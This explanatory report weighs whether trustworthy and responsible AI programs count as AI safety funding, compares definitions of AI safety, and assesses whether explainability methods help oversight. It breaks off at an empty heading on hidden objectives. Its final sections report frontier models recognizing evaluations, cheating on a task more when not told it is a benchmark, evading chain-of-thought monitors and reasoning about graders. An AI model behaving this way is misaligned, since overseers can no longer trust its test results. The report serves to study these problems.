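# Whether trustworthy and responsible AI programs count as AI safety research

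## What do trustworthy and responsible AI programs fund?

Governments use the names "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" for programs that fund research on the fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness, accountability and ethics of artificial intelligence. Such a program usually funds several of these subjects through a single grant. The related term "AI safety research" has no settled definition. A broad definition includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, while a narrow one includes only research on severe risks from highly capable AI, such as large-scale misuse or the loss of human control. The same budget line can therefore count as AI safety spending under one definition but not the other.

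The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a US university consortium, holds a $20 million award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Someone with a broad definition of AI safety has good reason to count the whole award as safety funding, because the institute works on harms from AI and, according to its *Outreach* page, hosted the first plenary meeting of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium with NIST. Someone with a narrow definition would count none of it, because the institute focuses on law, public participation and trust and has no stated aim concerning catastrophic risk.

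### The official lists

Two official documents supply much of the vocabulary of these programs. The American one, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), is a chapter of the agency's framework for managing AI risk. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure against attacks and resilient to unexpected events; transparent enough for people to hold someone accountable for it; explainable and interpretable in its outputs; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. Validity, meaning that a system does its intended job, is the base for the rest. NIST is revising the framework because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove some topics, including diversity, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

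The European list is older. It appears in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of a panel called the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which received more than 500 comments on its first draft. The panel wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and turned this into seven requirements. They match the American characteristics only roughly:

| EU requirement (2019) | Nearest NIST characteristic (2023) |
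|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No entry of its own; human intervention comes up under "safe" |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
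| Societal and environmental well-being | No entry of its own |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Both lists treat safety as one part of trustworthiness. They don't settle whether research on trustworthiness is a kind of safety research, and a tally of AI safety spending depends on that question. NIST's idea of safety is close to that of ordinary engineering. It says a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, and that developers should learn from how transportation and healthcare handle safety. But NIST also recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behavior, which people who worry about losing control of advanced AI also want.

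NIST treats the characteristics together because they trade off against each other. For instance, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can then affect fairness. Grouping the characteristics is therefore more than an administrative convenience, but it doesn't mean they are all equally relevant to every risk.

Researchers also don't agree on what trustworthy AI includes. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, Cano Córdoba (2025) treats the seven EU requirements as seven fields of study and finds that people still disagree about when an AI system deserves to be called trustworthy and about who gets to decide. The thesis also shows why it is hard to classify research by project, since one student's work covers several different problems. One part develops a "shield", software that overrides a controller's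 dangerous actions, and tests it on simulated cars that must not hit pedestrians. Another adapts the shield to enforce fairness between groups in a series of decisions. A third proposes a way to measure whether an artificial agent brought about an outcome intentionally.

### The components in everyday terms

Fairness research studies whether a system treats some groups worse than others without good reason. For example, a hiring tool is unfair if it ranks women below equally qualified men. NIST points out that a tool with balanced scores can still be unfair if people with disabilities can't use it.

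Privacy preservation means building and using models without exposing facts about the people in the data. A hospital might train a model on patient records in a way that prevents anyone who queries the model from working out a patient's diagnosis.

Explainable AI (XAI) methods give people reasons for a model's individual outputs. For example, if a bank's software rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that the applicant had missed two payments.

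Robustness is a model's ability to keep working on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. For example, a driverless car should still recognize a stop sign covered in snow or in stickers meant to mislead it.

Accountability means that someone must answer for what a system does and that the people it harms can seek redress. If software wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, there should be a record of how that happened and an official who must correct it.

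None of these examples involves an especially capable AI. The most capable systems can have versions of the same problems. For example, a user can try to trick a chatbot much as the stickers trick a camera. Each component has to be considered separately to see whether its methods for less capable systems also work on the most capable ones.

### TRAILS, strand by strand

NSF announced TRAILS in 2023 as one of seven new AI research institutes sharing $140 million. Each could receive up to $20 million over five years, according to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, with George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell universities as partners. According to NSF's announcement, the institute aimed to shift AI from a practice driven by technological innovation to one that attends to ethics, human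 rights and marginalized communities. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, gave a more technical motive. She said people's ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited and the institute could help. Nextgov's *NSF aims to drive democratization of AI with its funding*, a report on a briefing by NSF officials, also lists metrics of trustworthiness among the institute's tasks, along with studying government's role in promoting trust.

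TRAILS's *Research* page divides the work into four strands:

1. Participatory design, which brings a wider range of people into decisions about how to build and use AI. A professor of information studies who specializes in ethics leads it.
2. Methods and metrics, which develops measures and machine learning algorithms. Its leader is the computer scientist Tom Goldstein.
3. Sense-making, which studies how people understand AI systems and what leads them to an appropriate level of trust. Its leader, David Broniatowski, is an engineer who works on how groups make decisions under risk.
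4. Participatory governance, which studies how policymakers can encourage trust, participation and accountability. A professor of international affairs leads it.

Staff and students at Morgan State work across all four areas, mostly on AI in education. Only the methods and metrics area is machine learning research in the usual sense. The other three are closer to design, psychology and political science.

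The institute's grants in 2026 are similarly mixed. In March it announced 11 awards of up to $25,000 each to widen participation in AI, according to George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026). In August TRAILS gave just over $515,000 to five research teams. One is trying to make vision-language models, which process images and text together, fast and reliable enough to steer drones through cities. Another will use reports of AI incidents to study why people react differently to the same failure and which explanations restore their trust. The other three projects are a certificate course in responsible AI for public health workers, a way to detect trust in the wording of survey answers, and case studies of local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C. An engineer would most readily call the drone project safety work,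 though even that project studies a lightweight model in a small aircraft.

The word "trustworthy" in an institute's title is a poor guide to what it funds. NSTC's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), a report from the White House's science council, describes all 25 of the federal AI institutes. One is an institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography, where trustworthiness means the accuracy and reliability of forecasts. The institute for the foundations of machine learning doesn't have the word in its name, but it seeks theories of why neural networks succeed and reliable algorithms for safety-critical uses. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also requires the institutes, including those that work on crops and classroom teaching, to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI.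 Someone who read that clause literally could count the whole program as AI safety research. Agencies spent an estimated $118.5 million on the program in 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

### The European networks

The European Union funds much of its trustworthy AI research through networks of existing laboratories. An early one, TAILOR, dates from before the current research program, Horizon Europe. It ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*. CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, a progress report in the EU's database of research projects, lists 54 partners in 20 countries and over 100 scientific articles in the first 18 months. The partners started from questions of trust, such as how a radiologist can rely on a system that reads medical images. They addressed these questions by combining machine learning with optimization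 and reasoning, including older symbolic methods, in which programmers give a computer explicit facts and rules. Much of this is general AI research motivated by trustworthiness, and it might make systems more capable as well as more reliable.

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) has a more specific program. It came out of a 2021 Horizon Europe call for networks of AI excellence centers and ran from September 2022 to August 2026, with €7,434,058.75 from the EU, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* page. British and Swiss money brought the total to about €10 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022). In the project description on CORDIS, the three research programs are technical robustness and safety, privacy-preserving techniques, and human agency and oversight. These match three of the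 expert group's seven requirements almost word for word, so ELSA turned part of the official list into a research agenda. The planned applications were health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing.

What ELSA went on to do reached further than this plan.

*ELSA* (Angelov, 2026), a presentation by one of the project's leaders, reports more than 200 publications. One analyzes a 2024 contest in attacking and defending large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Another combines explanations of image classifications with a robustness guarantee. Members also took part in a panel on "Loss of Control" at a workshop of the EU's AI Office, and worked with the organization SaferAI on an "uplift" study of how AI affects cybersecurity risk. The panel and the study would interest someone who defines AI safety narrowly. Other money went to quite different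 purposes. By June 2025, ELSA had given twelve start-ups and small companies €60,000 each, according to CVC's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025). The total of €720,000 equals almost a tenth of the EU grant.

ELSA's grant has run out, and its members have moved on to successor projects, including ELLIOT, which is about large multimodal models. Another network, dAIEDGE, ended the same month. According to CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI*, it received €10.7 million from the EU for "distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable" AI at the edge, meaning AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data. Trustworthiness is only one of the four qualities listed.

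### Responsible AI UK

Responsible AI UK, led by the University of Southampton, is the largest and most spread out of the programs described here. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, gave it £31 million for four years, and UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* mentions a further £4 million. The program later reported that it had put over £17 million into projects.

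Its leader, Gopal Ramchurn, said in the launch announcement that AI "won't threaten humanity" (University of Southampton, 2023). The announcement emphasized users' well-being and rights and the effects on society. Someone who sorts grants by the intentions behind them could conclude from this that none of the program's grants count as AI safety research.

The portfolio mostly fits that statement. As of November 2026, RAi UK lists projects on AI in policing, audits in which people without technical training look for harms, the limitations of language models in medicine, and voice tools that write up clinical notes in the National Health Service. The annual report from RAi UK (2025) adds bias in music generation and a fellowship for a decision system for banana processing. But it also says that the program's researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks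 of advanced AI by about 100 experts, with Ramchurn as a senior adviser on sustainability. In September 2026, Ramchurn also contributed to a post on the program's site about assessing frontier AI (the most capable current models). The people and subject matter overlap with AI safety more than the launch statement suggests, but the overlap is hard to quantify in pounds.

### Three ways to count

A total for AI safety research funding can treat these programs in three ways. The first is to count them in full, which follows most directly from the broad definition. TRAILS then adds $20 million, and Responsible AI UK adds £35 million, which includes funding for work on banana processing. This method is easy to apply and check because it needs only the published budgets.

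Excluding the programs entirely is just as easy, and it suits the narrow definition if the relevant work inside them is small or incidental. But the total then omits ELSA's work on attacks against language models along with its support for start-ups.

The remaining choice is to count these programs in part, which requires a rule for deciding which part. One could select by component, by the kind of AI system studied, or by project. If, hypothetically, TRAILS's four strands had equal budgets and only the methods and metrics strand qualified, the institute would add $5 million. A different rule might include the governance work and exclude the work on drones. The result also depends on when a program is classified. Someone who classified ELSA from its 2022 plan would have found robustness, privacy and oversight in six fields of application, but could not have known about the later study of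 AI and cyberattacks.

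## What counts as AI safety research, and who draws the line where?

Deciding how much of an umbrella program counts as AI safety research requires a definition of AI safety research. Three are in common use. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare them in *What Is AI Safety?* and argue that the broadest is the best one for the field. If they are right, research on bias or privacy counts as AI safety research just as much as research on AI systems that escape human control.

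### Three definitions

Under the broad definition, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety research, whatever the kind of harm. This includes research on a chatbot's racist output and research on how AI could help terrorists make biological weapons.

The second definition restricts the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic harm from future AI systems. It is the narrow definition with the word "future" added, which matters later in the argument.

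The third definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies the hazards of a built system, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the overall risk. To qualify, a project must use the methods of safety engineering as well as aim to reduce harm, since otherwise this definition would be the same as the broad one. Testing how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs qualifies, but a philosophical argument that intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power doesn't, and neither does a proposal to license developers according to how much computing power they use in training. The engineering definition therefore leaves out some of the work most directly about human extinction.

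Here is how the three definitions would sort some example projects:

| Project | Broad | Narrow | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a hiring tool for bias against women | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses hazard or risk analysis |
| Finding prompts that make a language model explain how to build a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating the chance that AI systems will seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
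| Designing licenses for the largest training runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explaining a loan refusal so that the applicant can challenge it | Not necessarily | No | No |

### Who uses which definition

British official bodies have leaned toward the broad definition. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute announced about 20 exploratory grants with UKRI, which also funds Responsible AI UK. The institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) describes AI safety as protecting society from "present and future harms" from AI. Much of Responsible AI UK's portfolio, such as its work on AI in policing, could count as safety research under that description.

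*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives more British examples. The discussion paper for the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed societal harms, including bias and disruption to labor markets, alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organization, asked the government that year for an "expansive" definition. According to *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems.

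Harding and Kirk-Giannini list bodies that seem to accept the broad definition, but two of their examples fit poorly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University defines AI safety as a kind of machine learning research concerned with "unintended behavior". That leaves out policy work and deliberate misuse, so it is closer to the engineering definition. The US AI Safety Institute said its purpose was to understand and mitigate the "risks of advanced AI". That covers any kind of harm, but only from advanced systems, so a study of bias in a simple lending model wouldn't count.

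The narrow definition is common among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for this research, said that powerful misaligned AI might be "the greatest risk to our civilization" so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, influential in the field's early years, warns of AI systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". The European Network for AI Safety describes the field as protecting humanity from "uncontrollable AI scenarios".

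Some statements fall between the broad and narrow definitions. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field broadly but adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks", meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research on machine learning safety has an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Both statements emphasize certain risks without excluding others, and only an exclusion would remove a fairness grant from a total of AI safety funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini nonetheless treat both as signs of the narrow definition.

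They explain the mixture by distinguishing the concept people think they use from the one they actually use. Many AI safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition if asked, but in practice they often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to the field or outside it.

Some supporters of the engineering definition hope it will unite the two camps. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed that researchers evaluate generative AI with "a system safety approach", which they thought could cover the concerns of both ethics and safety researchers. Fearnley and Habli use the engineers' idea of safety as a baseline, which, like NIST's, concerns harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that the word has widened from this baseline to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder effects on people's mental well-being. They call this "concept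 creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm.

They count human extinction as an addition to a concept that already covered human health because existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. On their account, then, the older core of the concept includes neither TRAILS's concern with marginalized communities nor the fear of a superintelligent AI. Wang, by contrast, says the Blueprint's approach draws on conventional safety science even though it covers discrimination. The two accounts are compatible if the Blueprint took its methods from safety science and added to the list of harms.

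### The case for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They don't claim that the broad definition is what everyone already means by the term. A good definition, they say, should explain why the projects everyone accepts as AI safety research belong to a single field. They also want it to help reduce harm from AI, because a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult.

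Accepted AI safety research ranges widely, from philosophical work on whether agents would seek power to technical work on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs that a system isn't meant to handle. These projects share few methods, but they all aim to reduce harm from AI, and the broad definition is based on that shared aim.

The narrow definition does worse here, in their view, because most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Research on misleading inputs, training models with human feedback or interpreting their internal workings has no special connection to catastrophe, since the same technique can help against a small harm or a very large one. Requiring projects to be about catastrophic risk from future systems would exclude a lot of research that people already regard as central to the field.

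Another argument is that social harms and catastrophic risks are continuous. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their output reflects the text in their training data. Someone who studies only the bomb-making instructions misses part of the explanation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that some catastrophic risks are larger versions of harms that social researchers already study. One example is AI that undermines democratic processes so badly that people lose political power for good.

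They conclude that any narrower definition would risk hiding connections like these. Any wider one would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is unclear what the field's projects would then have in common.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are expected to prevent, and its politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers every kind of harm but accepts only engineering methods. The second and third communities will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm than the ones they chose. The first has no such restriction, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect it to prevent more harm.

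They have two further complaints about the second community. First, technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist, and researchers in the second community would also have to argue that their results will carry over to future systems. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that already worried about catastrophe would bother to make that argument, so people would qualify under the definition as much for their beliefs as for their research. Second, companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as safety-washing.

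Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion from the research literature. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mostly peer-reviewed work and finds a great deal of safety research on practical problems with current systems. They call for a pluralistic conception of the field. Their review is good evidence that safety research extends well beyond existential risk, though the number of papers in any such review depends on what the reviewers accept as safety research.

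### What the broad definition leaves out

Even the broad definition excludes some work in umbrella programs, because it requires a project to aim at reducing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list several kinds of research on AI and ethics that don't have this aim. Much of this research asks who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, which isn't naturally a question about harm. Some people also value transparency for its own sake, and think that someone subject to an important decision should get an explanation even if it prevents no harm.

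Research on algorithmic recourse falls outside AI safety. It aims to help people understand a decision and perhaps challenge it, as when a bank tells an applicant about two missed payments, but such an explanation may be of little use to someone who wants to improve the model. Work on accountability also falls outside, since its proposals aim primarily at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. The same is true of research on how AI could help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation, and of much of the philosophical work on whether some outcome is a harm at all.

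Parts of the programs in the previous section therefore fail the broad test. TRAILS's strand on participatory governance may be more about legitimacy than reducing harm. Responsible AI UK's fellowship on banana processing fails unless the decision system is meant to protect someone. ELSA's support for start-ups qualifies only to the extent that their products were meant to reduce harm. Counting a program's whole budget as safety research is a convenient approximation, but the broad definition doesn't justify it.

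Someone has to sort the grants to get a careful total, whether the definition of safety research is broad or narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to more than one field, so a study of how to explain loan decisions could still count as safety research if it also aimed to prevent wrongful refusals. The person sorting would have to find out what each project aims to do, usually from the researchers' own description.

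A version of the complaint about the two teams therefore applies to the broad definition. Suppose both teams make the same image classifier more robust, one to prevent car crashes and the other to get a better benchmark score. Under this definition, only the first is doing AI safety research, although the experiments are identical. The broad definition is easier to satisfy than the narrow one because almost any applicant can mention a harm that the work might prevent, but this makes the total depend heavily on how people write grant applications.

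### Setting priorities and measuring neglect

A definition that is good for organizing a research community may still be bad for measuring spending. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on reducing harm from AI, with $95 million going to the fairness, privacy and reliability of everyday products and $5 million to catastrophic risk. The $100 million total is correct, but someone who wants to know whether the government neglects catastrophic risk needs the $5 million figure.

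A national total for medical research doesn't show how much goes to malaria, and people can ask for the malaria figure without denying that the rest is medicine. Likewise, measuring spending on catastrophic risk requires a narrow category, whatever the whole field is called. Someone who suspects that governments neglect algorithmic bias needs a separate figure for that too.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument applies to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, under whatever name. A category in a spending table is much less than a discipline, since it has no conferences and doesn't determine whom politicians consult. They could fairly answer that such categories tend to become fixed. Boundaries have more influence once funding bodies adopt them, and a spreadsheet category could become an eligibility rule for grants. That is a good reason to publish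 the narrow figure alongside the others instead of calling it the total for AI safety.

Their ideal community would even need the narrow figure. It ranks projects by the harm they can be expected to prevent, which depends partly on what others already fund. An extra million dollars will usually achieve less on a problem that already gets hundreds of millions than on a similar problem that gets almost nothing. The community would therefore have to know what it spends on each kind of harm to rank projects well.

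Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry that catastrophic risk would lose priority under the broad definition. They reply that it would lose only its *automatic* priority. The first community will still put work on catastrophic risk first if it prevents more harm than other work, and shouldn't otherwise. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm.

The reply is reasonable for a community that can estimate the value of its projects. Real funders can do this only roughly, and their estimates are especially uncertain for events that have never happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini remark that work on existing systems is easier to assess, which suggests that a grant panel would find proposals for such work most convincing. A funder with a broad remit could drift toward those proposals without deciding that catastrophes matter less. So the reply answers a worry about how to set priorities,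 but funders would still need to measure spending on catastrophic risk separately to notice this drift.

The argument from continuity also supports a shared research agenda better than it supports a combined spending total. Developers who filter a language model's training text might remove hate speech and bomb instructions together, so a grant for such filtering could reasonably count as work on both. But this overlap doesn't extend to a bank's lending model, which can treat applicants unfairly but can't produce bomb instructions. Two harms with the same cause may also need different remedies.

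The argument about present systems is stronger, but it mainly counts against using the word "future" in a narrow definition. A narrow definition can instead cover severe risks from highly capable AI, whether or not the system exists yet. Experiments on today's frontier models would then qualify without any argument about later models, though work on much simpler systems would still need an argument that its results apply to more capable ones.

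### The case for leaving the programs out

Some people who want to keep the narrow meaning think they used the phrase "AI safety" first. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that the AI "x-safety" community, people concerned that AI could cause human extinction, adopted the phrase around 2015. The author, who belongs to that community, writes that it wanted to make its concerns more respectable by including things like "making self-driving cars not crash", and that some members later popularized "AI existential safety" to fight the resulting "dilution".

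The author cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, as an example of this broadening. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the same paper as evidence that the field accepts the broad definition. Both readings are possible, since the paper could have been broad for tactical reasons and still have shaped what later researchers meant by "AI safety".

The post also says that people used to group AI ethics with car safety as "short-term safety", although the two fields were "almost entirely separate". The author dislikes the matching label "long-term safety" because it assumed that extinction was distant, when AI that could end humanity may arrive within a few years. This is another reason to drop "future" from the narrow definition.

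Fearnley and Habli begin their history with safety engineers and treat extinction as the later concern, whereas the blog post begins with people who feared extinction and treats self-driving cars as the later concern. Each history may be accurate for the group it follows, but neither determines how to classify a grant to TRAILS. Usage also varied within the UK institute. Its grants page used the broad definition, but according to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the other research director, Yarin Gal, identified as an AI safety researcher but not as an "AI existential safety" researcher.

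Some ethicists also dislike the broad usage. John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained after the 2023 summit that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". People can object to calling human rights a safety issue and still believe that those rights matter a great deal.

*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), from the White House, presented seven new NSF institutes, including TRAILS, as part of a package to protect people's rights and safety. A commenter on an online forum read the official summaries that year and judged the institutes "mostly irrelevant" to stopping AI from killing everyone. To the commenter, TRAILS sounded like a social justice project with no bearing on that goal. The commenter thought the education and agriculture institutes might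 do some minor good, while the one connecting AI with neuroscience might do harm by speeding up AI progress. The commenter was more hopeful about the cybersecurity institute, which plans to use AI agents to defend computer networks.

The commenter's estimate was a quick reaction to about a paragraph on each institute. The paragraph on TRAILS mentions only in passing whether technical solutions for AI can be trusted. Someone who also knew about the methods and metrics strand would have had to think harder about whether that work counted. The estimate may still be the better one for measuring spending on extinction risk. Even if the whole strand qualified and received a quarter of the money, the right figure would be closer to zero than to the full award.

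## Does explainable AI research help people oversee advanced AI?

Both the American and the European lists of what makes AI trustworthy include explainability. People can oversee a system better if they know why it acts as it does, so explainability sounds like the most useful of the listed components for controlling an advanced AI system. But much explainable AI (XAI) research was not meant to help with control, and its explanations can convince a customer or a doctor without describing what the model actually computed.

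### Explaining a refused loan

Feature attribution, a common XAI method, divides responsibility for a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by taking their income in tens of thousands of dollars and subtracting three times their number of missed payments. The bank refuses anyone who scores below zero. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and two missed payments scores 4 − 6 = −2, so the bank refuses the loan.

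The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how much the score changes when one input changes slightly. Here it is +1 for income and −3 for missed payments. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's figure for that input gives +4 for income and −6 for missed payments. These add up to the score, and the applicant can see from them that the missed payments were the problem. With only one missed payment, the score would have been 1 and the bank would have made the loan.

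Neural networks are harder to explain because their gradients vary from one input to another. Suppose the first two missed payments each lower the bank model's score by three points, and any after that have no effect. For an applicant with four, one more or one fewer makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though missed payments lowered the score by six points. A method called integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline, such as no missed payments, to the real input. The gradient is −3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is −1.5. Multiplying by four missed payments gives −6, which matches the six points the applicant lost.

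When the input is an image, the same calculation gives a number for every pixel, and these numbers form a picture called a saliency map. A doctor can use one to check whether a system that reads scans relied on the tumor or on a label in the corner of the film. An operator can use one to decide whether to act on an alarm. Like the loan applicant, they need to decide what to do about a single output from a system with a narrow task.

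### Early research on explanations

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large early program for users like these. It drew up the program in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing by Gunning (2017), lists questions a user would want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" Some teams built explainable models and ways of presenting the explanations, while another used psychological theories of explanation to work out how to evaluate them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the evaluations, which measured users' understanding, trust and task performance.

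Those measures make sense for a tool that people have to work with, but they are weaker evidence about the model itself, because a persuasive explanation can raise trust even if it is false. The program also ended a year before ChatGPT came out, so its results are out of date for today's frontier models.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether explanations are true. They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. In the loan example, replacing the weights +1 and −3 with random ones, such as −2 and +0.5, changes the attributions from +4 and −6 to −8 and +1. A method that still gave the missed payments a large negative attribution couldn't be describing the model.

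They applied this test to image classifiers. Starting with the layer nearest the output, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, until no learned weights were left. As they went, they recomputed the saliency maps for images such as a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should. So did the maps from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced much the same image of the bird however many layers they randomized. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed the test.

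With integrated gradients and the gradient-times-input method, the signs of the attributions became scrambled almost at once, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird. This is largely because both methods multiply by the input, so an input of zero gets an attribution of zero under any weights. An applicant with no missed payments, for example, always gets zero for missed payments. Black pixels also have the value zero, so the outline of a white digit on a black background survives whatever the network has learned.

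In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained networks to memorize them. These networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compared the test to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanation stays the same, it did not explain the link between scan and diagnosis. They also found that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

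This experiment is old and used networks that are small by current standards, and it didn't discredit feature attribution as a whole. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the randomized weights. A later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), includes both tests among the ways to evaluate a method. It notes that the methods that fail had done very well on the other measures.

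### Models that recognize tests

A plausible but wrong explanation is a bigger problem when the system itself may mislead people. People who oversee frontier models can't assume, as DARPA's users could, that a system will behave in the field as it did in trials, because frontier models often recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested, citing its system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

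A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests how much this can distort a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher posting as peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the researcher added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and the author calls it tentative. Still, anyone who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have greatly underestimated how often it cheated without it.

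Testers can vary a label like that and see what happens without looking inside the model. A suspicion that the model forms by itself and never mentions is harder to deal with. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario it was given, and warns that such reasoning may not stay legible in the chain of thought. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

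Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers expect behavioral evidence to be insufficient for this reason, especially as models become more like agents. They give fairness as another example, since on some views whether an algorithm discriminates depends on both its decisions and how it reaches them. Evidence about a model's internal workings could therefore help people identify both a biased lending model and a deceptive frontier model.

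### How mechanistic interpretability works

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that evidence. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers begin by looking for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites the activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary, then approximately rebuilds the original numbers from those few. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the labels in Claude Mythos Preview included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

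Next, researchers trace how the features combine by working out which ones strengthen or weaken features in later layers and which ones lead to the output. If a model ends a couplet with "rabbit", for example, the trace might show that a feature for rabbits became active before the second line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this kind of planning in Claude Opus 4.6.

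A trace is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. Researchers could suppress the rabbit feature while the model writes. If the line then ends on a different rhyme, the feature was causing the model to choose "rabbit". If the line still ends with "rabbit", the trace is wrong or incomplete.

The same kind of intervention can help with safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. In principle, this lets testers see how the model behaves when it treats a scenario as real. Feature attribution on the input can't do that, because "this is a test" may not be written anywhere in the input.

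### Searching for hidden objectives

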